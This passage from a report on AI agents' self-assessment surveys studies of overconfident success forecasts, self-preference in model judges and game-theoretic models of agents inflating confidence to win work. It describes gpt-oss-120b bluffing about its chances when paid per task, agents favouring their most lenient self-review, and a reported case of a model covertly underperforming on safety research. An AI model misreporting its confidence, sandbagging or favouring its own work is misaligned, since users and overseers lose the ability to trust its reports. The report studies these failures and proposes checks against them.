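| AUROC at 75% of the steps | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC of the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC when looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

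The estimates for finished patches were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. With the payoffs used earlier, a user who delegated every task because of these estimates would net 1.00 per task with GPT, 0.20 with Claude and −0.30 with Gemini, compared with 5 for doing the work themselves. Gemini's estimates before starting work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rate some tasks as harder than others.

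Seeing the finished patch did not help the models tell successes from failures. All three had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than after it, although with only 100 tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the agent from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent put the chance of success at 45% beforehand because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting, which it could not look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

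Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. A user who stopped an attempt whenever confidence dropped would have abandoned successful attempts as well as failed ones. At 75% of the steps, Claude's average estimate was 10 points below its true success rate. It then rose to 61% for the finished patch.

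This decline contrasts with the earlier study, in which the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident. In that study, the working model judged its own progress within the same conversation, while here a separate agent read the record of the attempt. That may explain part of the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

### Looking for faults

Telling the agent to look for bugs improved calibration more than any other method in the study. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Across the three models, the share of failed patches that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. One failed patch was a one-line fix that the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success because it resembled neighbouring code. The fault-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the new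 field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

Lower estimates are bound to look better calibrated when most attempts fail, so Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the estimates had fallen more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT's estimates fell almost equally, by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones. Platt scaling, which needs no new prompt, reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01. However, GPT's AUROC was so close to chance that the recalibrated estimates may have been about 35% for nearly every patch.

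The prompt may have helped the other two models distinguish failed patches from successful ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Neither difference was significant, and the longer review raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. Merging a broken patch would cost much more, so the prompt is worth trying if the user checks whether it helps their model make this distinction.

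### Newer models and longer tasks

Newer models still make overconfident forecasts. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models for their chance of success on command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest open-weight models on such tasks. The other two, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, are small enough to run on a personal device. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on this kind of work. The table shows the results on TBLite, a set of 100 tasks.

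| | Success rate | Overestimate | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

GLM-5.2 was clearly the best calibrated, but predicting its average success rate for every task would have been slightly more accurate than using its forecasts. Subtracting its average overestimate of 0.13 from every forecast lowers its Brier score by the square of that overestimate, 0.017, to about 0.19. The corrected forecasts are hardly better than predicting the average every time, so most of the useful information was in the average. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the three models overestimated by 15, 24 and 41 points, because their forecasts fell less than their success rates.

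Models that predict the same chance of success on a task can have very different success rates. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Models' forecasts of their own success seem to reflect the difficulty of the task more than the quality of the attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The stated confidence of two untrained agents had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.74 when the successes and failures came from different tasks, but only 0.65 for both agents when they came from repeated attempts at the same task. On these repeated attempts, counting the steps taken so far did better, at 0.75 and 0.68. Such reports could still help a user choose which tasks to delegate, but they are much less useful for deciding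 whether to stop an attempt under way.

Warnings of failure also come late in larger models. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested several measures of uncertainty on five models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, as they carried out long research tasks. The measures predicted failure only weakly until the agent was 80% to 90% of the way through, then improved sharply, by which time the user had paid for most of the work. The signal may come late partly because agents often switch from one line of search to another, so early uncertainty can be about an approach that doesn't affect the final answer.

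### Preferring one's own work

Researchers use "self-preference" to mean a model's tendency to choose its own output beyond what its quality justifies. It differs from self-attribution bias, the tendency to judge the same piece of work more favourably because it appears to be one's own. Self-preference involves a choice between different works, so differences in quality and taste can easily be mistaken for it, as when a model chooses its own work over somebody else's because it is better.

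*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six recent models did tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. These tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, yet the models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

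This is a serious failure for a user who would rely on such a comparison, whatever its cause. But it doesn't show that the model preferred the work because it had written it. A model that can't recognise what makes the human work better might just as readily prefer another model's inferior work.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They took questions on which a judge model had given an inferior answer and compared two probabilities:

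self-preference = P(judge prefers its own inferior answer to a better one) − P(judge prefers another model's inferior answer to the same better one)

If the judge is merely unsure which answer is right, both probabilities are high and the difference is close to zero. The researchers repeated four earlier studies, using nine datasets and 16 models. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. About half of the reported results were no longer statistically significant.

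The remaining bias was larger in some of the more capable judges. On a set of open-ended requests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 chose its own inferior answers 37.6% of the time, and authorship explained 4.9 percentage points of that. The 32-billion-parameter version chose them 22.3% of the time, but authorship explained 11.9 percentage points.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, reached a compatible result with newer models. They paired responses of almost equal quality and measured how often each judge chose its own, compared with a baseline that excluded its own responses. Across 20 models, more capable models did not tend to show less bias, and in some comparisons they showed more.

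This method's weak point is how it defines equal quality. Two other AI models scored the responses from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted two responses as equal if their scores differed by 0.25 or less. On deliberately close cases, this agreed with human experts' judgements 79.8% of the time. So some pairs were probably unequal, and a judge that chose its own response in one of them may have been right.

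*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models from 2025 and 2026 each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200. Each model then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher, but Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower.

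Much of this reflected quality, since nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. But a version of the analysis that let bias vary found substantial differences between judges, so a user still has to test the particular model.

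### Judging the same work more kindly

Self-attribution bias is easier to isolate because the work stays the same. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches for software problems and then rate their correctness from 0 to 10. In the baseline, the model rated a patch presented in a user message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it rated the patch either in the reply where it wrote the patch or in its next reply.

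In the new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next reply and to 0.89 in the same reply. Given one working patch and one broken patch, the ratings favored the broken one about 1% of the time in the new conversation and about 11% of the time in the same reply. The separation got worse because GPT-5, when rating its own code, raised its ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones, which recalibration can't correct.

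The bias was strongest when the model had just written the work itself. It was much weaker or absent when the researchers inserted another author's work into the conversation as if the model had written it. Tests of self-ratings should therefore use work the model produced itself, in the conversation where it would normally give the rating. A test on a fixed set of samples would make the ratings look more accurate than they are. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

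Khullar and colleagues found that simply telling a model "you wrote this" had very little effect. Chae and colleagues did find an effect. In their second experiment, they described the same story selection either as the judge's own or as the work of another language model. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, whoever had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under that label, but they differed in how the labels changed their scores from the unlabelled ones, as shown below.

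| | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |

The two studies may disagree because they used different kinds of task. A label has more room to influence a judgement of taste, such as how appealing a set of story ingredients is, than a judgement of whether a patch passes its tests. The label's effect also varied with the kind of judgement within a single task. When the judges scored research proposals from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

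The excess confidence that chat models have in answers presented as their own, discussed earlier, seems to be the same bias in another form.

### Effects on a trust score

If a model's capability profile sets the base rate for its trust score, errors in the profile matter most at cold start, before anyone has checked the model's results. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 90% of tasks and a weak one on 50%, but both describe themselves as 70% reliable, much as Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. A user with a delegation threshold of 0.75 would delegate to neither. This is right for the weak model, but the user forgoes an average gain of 1.50 on each task withheld from the strong one. The error shrinks quickly once someone checks results. With the Beta score and a base rate of 0.70, 20 typical results raise the strong model's score to 0.88 and lower the weak one's to 0.52.

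Inflated ratings of finished work can do more lasting harm if they remain part of the score. Suppose a designer averages each model's success rate in the software study with its average estimate of its finished patches.

| | Success rate | Self-estimate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

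Gemini now ranks above Claude, although it solved fewer tasks, because it overestimated itself more. Checking more tasks would not correct this ranking, since the designer always gives the self-estimate half the weight.

Labels can change a ranking in the same way when models rate one another. A shift of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that scored its own work and a rival's with the authors' names attached would typically rank its own first if the rival's was better by less than that.

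Models can underestimate their abilities and still overestimate their success, because the two judgments answer different questions and probably draw on different evidence. When a model describes its general abilities, it seems to rely on what its training text says about older models, which is out of date for a strong new one. When it rates a patch, it has the patch in front of it, and bad code often looks plausible. The software tasks were also so hard that the models failed at most of them, and the hard-easy effect would push their estimates too high on such tasks. Part of the contrast may also arise because the studies tested different models.

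A single correction for "overconfidence" would therefore make some self-assessments less accurate. Claude's estimates for finished patches were 34 points too high, but subtracting 34 points from its average estimate of 17% three-quarters of the way through the work would give a negative probability. The same correction would also lower a capability profile that is already modest. Each kind of self-assessment needs its own comparison with outcomes at each stage of the work when the user asks for it.

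### Fresh contexts, hidden authorship and other judges

The easiest remedy is to ask for the rating in a new conversation. In the patch-rating study, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 or 0.92 to 0.99 without using another model. A new conversation removes the bias that comes from having just written the work, but it doesn't help if the model lacks the skill to judge it. Kaddour and colleagues also gave the finished patch to a separate agent, and its AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58. Their tasks were harder, and the two teams selected and marked their patches differently, so readers shouldn't expect a new conversation to give 0.99 in general.

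Hiding the author's name is easy and removes the effect of labels, but the text may still reveal who wrote it. In the story study, a simple statistical classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% for guessing, even though there was no prose to recognise. The judges showed no self-preference on average, so they apparently did not notice or use the pattern. Ordinary prose and code contain many more clues. A second model can rewrite every text in the same style before the comparison, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals, but rewriting may also change what the judge is supposed to assess.

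A different judge can't favour its own work in this way, but it helps mainly if it is also a better judge. Suvarna and colleagues had three models choose the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. The table shows how often the chosen attempt succeeded.

| Judge | TBLite | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B itself | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
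| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect judge | 85.0% | 56.2% |

Replacing Qwen with the closely related Tmax-9B gained little more than one point, while replacing it with GLM-5.2 gained 8 to 10. Even the self-ratings were useful for choosing among attempts, beating a random choice by at least 12 points on both sets. They were far less useful for judging whether a particular attempt had succeeded. On one task, Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successful when only one was.

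A different model is not always a stricter judge. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own patches estimates 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Part of both gaps was probably justified, because GPT solved more tasks than the others. Still, every model was overconfident about its own patches and about each other model's. Agreement among models from different companies was also little protection against error. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When asked to look for problems, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

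Asking the judge a different question can also reduce self-preference when no better judge is available. Yang and colleagues had judges compare responses on separate criteria instead of choosing an overall winner, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average but left most of it in place. Step-by-step reasoning is less promising, since Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that it helps.

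The value of several reviews depends on the rule used to combine them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, frontier agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by the same team, the agents' own reviews had already raised many of the experts' objections. The reviews were still too mild. R&D World reports that over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the self-review never recommended acceptance and mostly returned a "weak reject".

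The agents then gave too much weight to their most lenient review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports. The study covered only two projects, so it can't show how common this is. But it suggests that the user, not the agent under review, should decide in advance how to combine the ratings, and should see all of them.

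## Do models report truthfully when the report decides whether they are used?

The errors described so far could all be honest mistakes. But when a user relies on a model only if it reports high confidence, and someone profits from that reliance, the report also becomes a way to get work. An agent that earns a fee per task then has a reason to report more confidence than its own best estimate, and knowing its limits better would not remove that reason. This can happen without anyone intending it. Arghal and colleagues point out that developers commonly train models on human feedback, which other researchers have found can make models manipulative or sycophantic.

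### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing and cannot be verified. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a message can convey. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver's response affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and messages can be more informative when the interests are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, fixed errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.)

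Suppose an agent's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The user wants an accurate estimate, and the agent wants the user's estimate to be five points too high. If the user believed exact figures, the agent would add five points to the figure it reports. The user would learn to subtract five, the agent would then add ten, and soon the user could no longer infer the agent's chance of success from an exact figure.

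An agent that wants the user's estimate to be 5 points too high can still report truthfully if its reports are vague. The most informative stable arrangement has three possible reports: "below 13%", "13% to 47%" and "above 47%". The user takes each to mean the middle of its range, which is 7%, 30% or 73%. An agent with a 40% chance would like the user to believe 45%. Since 45% is closer to 30% than to 73%, it reports the true range. If the agent wanted the estimate to be 25 points too high, the user could learn nothing from its reports.

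An agent paid for every delegated task has interests even further from the user's, because it benefits from getting the task however likely it is to fail. If one message led to delegation and another did not, it would always send the first. Its reports can be informative only if something else discourages it from misreporting, such as a penalty for inaccuracy or a reputation worth protecting.

### Scoring rules when the forecaster has a stake

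Penalizing inaccurate reports with a proper scoring rule guarantees truthful ones only if the forecaster cares about nothing but the score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall. The mayor will move a ceremony from the park to that hall if the forecaster says rain is likely, so the forecaster has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

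Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is at least 50%, and the forecaster believes the probability is 40%. Under the Brier score, reporting 50% worsens the forecaster's expected score by 0.1² = 0.01, so the forecaster gains by lying if the owner offers a favour worth more than that. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between report and belief, so it is very small for a small lie, which is enough to change the decision when the forecaster's belief is near the threshold.

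Heavier penalties reduce misreporting but don't eliminate it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a company that must tell an auditor how often its AI system will face each kind of situation, and that can improve its chance of certification by understating how often the difficult kinds will occur. If that chance varies smoothly with the declaration, the company generally benefits from some false declaration, however large the penalty. But the penalty limits how much failure the company can hide behind a certified claim, and quadrupling the penalty halves that limit.

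The user can also take the agent's incentive to lie into account when deciding which reports to approve. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study an agent that loses the squared difference between its report and its true chance of success, and gains a prize if the user approves it. In their example, the prize is worth 0.09 and the user breaks even when the agent's true chance of success is 40%. If the user approves every report of at least 40%, an agent with a 10% chance loses as much by reporting 40% as it gains from the prize, because 0.3² = 0.09, so every agent with a chance above 10% gets approved.

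The user can fix this by raising the approval threshold to 70%. An agent whose true chance is below 40% would then have to overstate it by more than 30 points, and the penalty for that exceeds the reward for approval. Agents between 40% and 70% all report exactly 70% and get approved, as they should. The user makes the same decisions as if they could see every agent's true chance, even though many reports are false. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that whenever such perfect screening is possible, the user's best approval rule gives some agents a reason to misreport.

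This works for a single yes-or-no decision, but a report of 70% could now mean any chance from 40% to 70%. Using that report as a trust score would mislead users with other thresholds. The user must also know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, which is hard to find out for a model whose incentives come from training. A high threshold also leaves little room above it. With the delegation threshold of 0.75 used earlier and the same prize, an agent with a 71% chance would still gain by claiming 100%.

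A forecast also can't be scored if the agent never attempts the task. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that a standard proper scoring rule does not produce truthful reports when the outcome of only one option becomes known. Suppose a user delegates a task only if the agent reports at least a 75% chance of success, and pays it 1 minus the squared error on each delegated task and nothing on the others. An agent with a 70% chance of success has an incentive to exaggerate, because it earns nothing by telling the truth and expects about 0.79 if it claims 75%. If the agent instead pays the squared error as a fine, an agent with an 80% chance has an incentive to under-report, because it expects to lose 0.16 by telling the truth and nothing by claiming 70%.

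The problem is general. According to *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision-maker using a single agent's predictions cannot always take the best available action.

### The players and payoffs of the Confidence Game

Most users of AI agents have no scoring rule. They pay the fee whether or not the task succeeds, and the agent's only incentive to show restraint is that users may stop using it. Arghal and colleagues model this as a two-round game between a user and an agent.

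The agent's ability and honesty are hidden and fixed. An honest agent always reports its true chance of success, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most in fees. In the version the researchers tested on a language model, each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. A high-ability agent finds 80% of its tasks easy, and a low-ability agent 20%. The agent sees whether its task is easy or hard and reports either "85%" or "15%". The user then delegates the task or does it personally.

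| | User's average payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| User does the task | 0.50 | 0 |
| User delegates an easy task | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| User delegates a hard task | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Success is worth 1, the user's own effort costs 0.50 and the fee for delegating is 0.10, so delegating is the better option only when the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The user picks the better option for the current round and never delegates just to learn about the agent.

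The user holds one belief about the agent's honesty and another about its ability, and updates both by Bayes' rule. The same event can raise one and lower the other. For example, a report of "15%" can make the agent look more honest but less able. The user finds out whether the agent succeeds only by delegating, so an agent that talks the user out of delegating also keeps the user from seeing it fail.

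Suppose the user thinks that half of all agents are honest and half have high ability, and expects every strategic agent to report "85%" on everything. Out of 100 tasks, 50 are easy, and all of them come with a high report. Strategic agents also send a high report on 25 of the 50 hard tasks. The chance of success after a high report is therefore

(50 × 0.85 + 25 × 0.15) / 75 = 0.617

This is just above the threshold, so the user delegates despite knowing about the bluffs. If only 30% of agents were honest, there would be 35 bluffs and the chance would fall to 0.562, so the user would never delegate.

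### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that truthful reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round, meaning that an agent could always do better by misreporting. In the last round, no future work is at stake, so an agent with a hard task gains a fee by claiming "85%" to a user who believes it.

Reputation does not keep the agent honest in the first round if the user expects every agent to tell the truth. Such a user takes a high report as proof that the task was easy and, because easy tasks fail 15% of the time, attributes a failure to bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore give a high report, collect the fee and lose no trust when it fails.

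The formal proof uses the same idea. If the user expects the truth, an agent that gives a high report earns the fee now plus whatever future work follows a high report, and an agent that gives a low report earns only the future work that follows a low report. Neither amount depends on whether the task is easy or hard, because the user learns nothing about the agent from the outcome. A strategic agent would therefore report differently on easy and hard tasks only if both reports were worth exactly the same to it. A low report would then have to bring more future work than a high one, to make up for the lost fee. But it can't, because a user who expects the truth thinks less of the agent's ability after a low report.

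### When inflation and under-reporting pay

How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how a bluff affects its reputation and how much it values the next fee. The table applies to a user who delegates only after a high report.

| Effect of a bluff if every strategic agent inflates | When the agent inflates on every hard task |
|---|---|
| The user's trust survives even a failure | Always |
| Trust survives a success but not a failure | When the current fee matters more than 85% of the next one |
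| Trust is lost whatever the outcome | When the current fee matters more than the next one |

The 85% is the chance that a hard task fails. When the current fee matters less than the threshold in the table, the agent bluffs on some hard tasks but not all. Bluffing cannot stop entirely, because the user would then go back to excusing every failure. In the middle row, making the agent still more patient does not lower the bluffing rate further.

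An agent benefits from under-reporting, such as claiming "15%" on an easy task, only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always give high reports on easy tasks, so this reading makes sense only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest. Even then, the strategic agents that under-report on easy tasks also over-report on some of the hard ones. Users this suspicious of high confidence are probably rare, so over-reporting is the more practical concern.

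### A language model in the agent's role

Arghal and colleagues tested a real model by giving the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it its true chance of success, so any false report would come from the incentives rather than a lack of self-knowledge. They paired each of 25 combinations of the user's beliefs with each of four weights on the first round's fee, and used 20 easy and 20 hard tasks in each of the 100 situations.

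The model reported "85%" on 56% of the hard tasks and on 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations. In the situations where theory predicts a bluff every time, it bluffed 72% of the time.

The model seems to hold back from inflating its reports because it misjudges the user. The researchers had it state the fee it expected in each round for each possible report. When the total expected fees differed, it chose the report with the higher total 95% of the time. But when the user was certain to accept a high report, it expected acceptance only 68% of the time. When the user would have kept trusting it whatever the outcome, it expected less than half of the next fee. A model that predicted users better might therefore inflate its reports more.

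The bluffing rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The 56% rate comes from a version that made the model work out its expected fees before reporting, and four other versions produced rates of 62% to 86%.

The researchers then used real multiple-choice mathematics questions, on which the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It answered each question twice, once with a plain request for its confidence and once inside the game. The table covers 1,088 such pairs of answers.

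| | Asked plainly | Asked inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy (before rounding) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but inflated confidence explains only part of the increase. Confidence rose by 3.5 points, while accuracy fell by 6.1. The researchers could not establish why the model answered less accurately inside the game. Accuracy still fell when they shortened the prompt or allowed longer answers.

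The smaller difference in reported confidence between right and wrong answers is more damaging, because recalibration cannot restore it. The reports also became cruder. Inside the game, 56% of them were exactly 100%, and 94% were multiples of ten, compared with 10% of the plain reports. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, delegating the answers with at least 90% confidence would net 6.18 per task when the model reported plainly but 4.90 when it reported inside the game, slightly less than the 5 from doing the task personally.

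These experiments show that a model can work out when inflating its report would increase its payoff, and act on that. They are much weaker evidence that models inflate their reports on their own initiative. The prompt told the model that it was "STRATEGIC", that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The plain request used for comparison had neither the fee nor these instructions, so their effects cannot be separated. The study also tested only one model, which is well behind the strongest current ones, and the "user" was a formula that applied Bayes' rule, not a person.

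An explicit instruction may still be realistic, since a provider could put one in a system prompt that users never see. Models can also conceal something about their work without such an instruction. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

### What the user loses

A user who delegates an easy task gains 0.25 over doing it personally, while one who is bluffed into delegating a hard task loses 0.45. Arghal and colleagues combined these payoffs with the model's measured bluffing rates and calculated that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of the benefit of an honest agent on average, and 85% with the worst prompt version.

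They divide this loss into a part that a better-informed user could avoid and a part that no user could. In the earlier example with 30% honest agents, the user would gain 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 over 100 tasks if every agent reported honestly. If every strategic agent inflates its report, a user who believes the reports also delegates 35 hard tasks, loses 35 × 0.45 = 15.75 on those and ends up 3.25 worse off than with no agent. A user who knows that strategic agents inflate their reports stops delegating and avoids the loss of 3.25, but still misses the gain of 12.5 because the reports no longer show which tasks are easy.

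In the full calculation, 71% of the loss was of this unavoidable kind, so warning users about inflated confidence would recover less than a third of what they lose. The unavoidable share rose from 59% when the user thought 10% of agents were honest to 95% when the user thought 90% were.

A higher share of capable agents reduces the damage but does not eliminate it. If every agent were strategic, a user who believed their reports would be better off with no agent unless at least 64% of them had high ability. Even if all of them had high ability, the user would lose 36% of the potential benefit. When more than 73% of agents had high ability, a user who knew about the bluffing but underestimated the agents' ability did worse than one who believed their reports.

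The exact percentages deserve little weight. About two-thirds of the trusting user's loss came in the second round, where the researchers assumed that strategic agents always inflate their self-assessments and did not measure what the model would do. A user who sometimes delegated to learn might also do better than their formula.

### Payments tied to outcomes

Paying the agent only when it succeeds looks like a natural fix, but an agent that can attempt tasks at no cost would still want every task, because any chance of payment is better than none. It also has to lose something when it fails. If success earns the agent 2 and failure costs it 3, its average payoff is

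2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3

The agent's expected payoff is positive only when *p*, its probability of success, is above 60%, the user's threshold in the game. The agent therefore benefits on average from a task exactly when the user would want to delegate it, and has nothing to gain by misleading the user about which tasks those are. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for failure has to be three times the reward for success. These payoffs encourage an honest yes or no, but not an exact percentage, since any figure above the threshold earns the agent the same payoff.

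Boutilier keeps a full scoring rule and adds a payment that cancels the forecaster's stake. The mayor could offer the forecaster the same amount if the park is chosen as the hall's owner offers if the hall is chosen. But the mayor has to know how much the owner is offering. Boutilier also shows how to limit misreporting and the harm it does when the mayor knows this only roughly, especially by penalizing errors most heavily near the point where the decision changes.

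A language model has no money to lose, so either its provider has to be fined or the penalty has to be part of its training. Fining the provider changes the reports only if the provider responds by changing the model or its instructions. A user who hires an agent for a few small tasks is unlikely to prompt such a change, but a large customer or a marketplace might.

### Random checks

Checking every claim is expensive, and Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, ask how few checks are enough. Their example is a home exam for which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them. Students want the highest grade they can get. The teacher sets a floor *f*, which everyone who claims *f* or less receives without a check. A higher claim *t* leads to a retest with probability

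(*t* − *f*) / (*t* + penalty)

Retested students who told the truth keep their grade, and those who lied lose it and incur any penalty. With a floor of 0.5 and no penalty, the teacher retests 44% of students who claim 0.9 and 17% of those who claim 0.6. A weak student who claims 0.9 keeps it 56% of the time, for an average grade of 0.5, the same as without lying. Lying brings no gain at any level. With a penalty of 1, the retest rates fall to 21% and 6%.

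The floor gives too high a grade to every student who deserves a grade below it. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can improve on this trade-off between checks and accuracy if telling the truth must always be a best choice and honest students must never lose by it.

A marketplace could check agents' capability profiles in this way, running more tests on agents that make higher claims. The proof assumes that one check reveals a student's exact competence, but an agent's success rate can only be measured over many tasks. Meir and colleagues also offer rules for noisy checks, though these may not be the best possible.

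The rule also assumes that every extra point is worth the same to the agent. A delegation threshold breaks this assumption, because crossing it can take an agent from no work to a great deal. The gain from a false claim then depends on the value of that work, and checks deter the claim only if

probability of a check ≥ value of the work / (value of the work + loss when a check exposes the lie)

If an agent caught making a false claim loses nine times what the work is worth, checking 10% of claims is enough to deter false ones. If the agent can register again under a new name, it loses almost nothing when caught, and the user would have to check nearly every claim.

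When a user decides not to give an agent a task, nobody learns how the agent would have done, so these tasks need separate checks. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the usual solution for groups of forecasters, which is to choose partly at random so that every option has some chance of being tried. This makes some decisions worse, so the paper proposes scoring forecasters on observable stand-ins for the outcomes instead.

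For a user of an AI agent, checking a random sample of "low" tasks, as suggested earlier, is often cheaper because the user can still do those tasks personally. In the earlier example, 32 of 100 tasks came with a "low" report. Checking one in twenty of them at a fee of 2.5 would cost 0.04 per task across all 100 tasks, while using the reports gained the user 0.50 per task. If the user also scores the agent, counting each check twenty times gives the same average score as checking every declined task.

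Such checks can expose under-reporting, but they do little to detect exaggeration. When a model exaggerates successfully, the user delegates the task to it and so already sees the outcome. A single failure may be bad luck, however, so the user needs many outcomes to identify exaggeration. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number needed scales with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting an exaggeration of five points takes about four times as many outcomes as detecting one of ten.

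### Reports with and without stakes

A user can also repeat the comparison from the mathematics experiment by asking for confidence on the same questions with and without a fee at stake. The two prompts in that experiment also differed in other ways, so they should be identical except for the fee if the user wants to find out whether the fee itself matters. The user should compare both the average confidence and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because the separation can get much worse while the average barely changes.

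In the model that Lovén and Tarkoma analyse, inflated reports cluster exactly at the approval threshold. A user can test for this by moving the threshold, for example from 80% to 90%. If the cluster moves with it, the agent is probably responding to the threshold rather than to the tasks. A cluster that stays at 80% is less suspicious, because language models favour round numbers even when nothing is at stake.

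Any recalibration should use reports the model gave under the same stakes as in actual use. A table fitted to reports given without those stakes would adjust an inflated "95%" as if it were a sincere one, which could leave the user worse off than if they had never asked, as the earlier example showed.

The comparison can miss incentives that training has built into the model. A model that developers rewarded whenever users accepted its answers may inflate its confidence even when the prompt mentions no fee, in which case the two sets of reports will look alike. A small difference is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and the user still has to check the reports against outcomes. If the difference is large, the user has good reason to stop delegating based on the reports until someone has tested them under real stakes.

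## How do people respond to a model's stated confidence?

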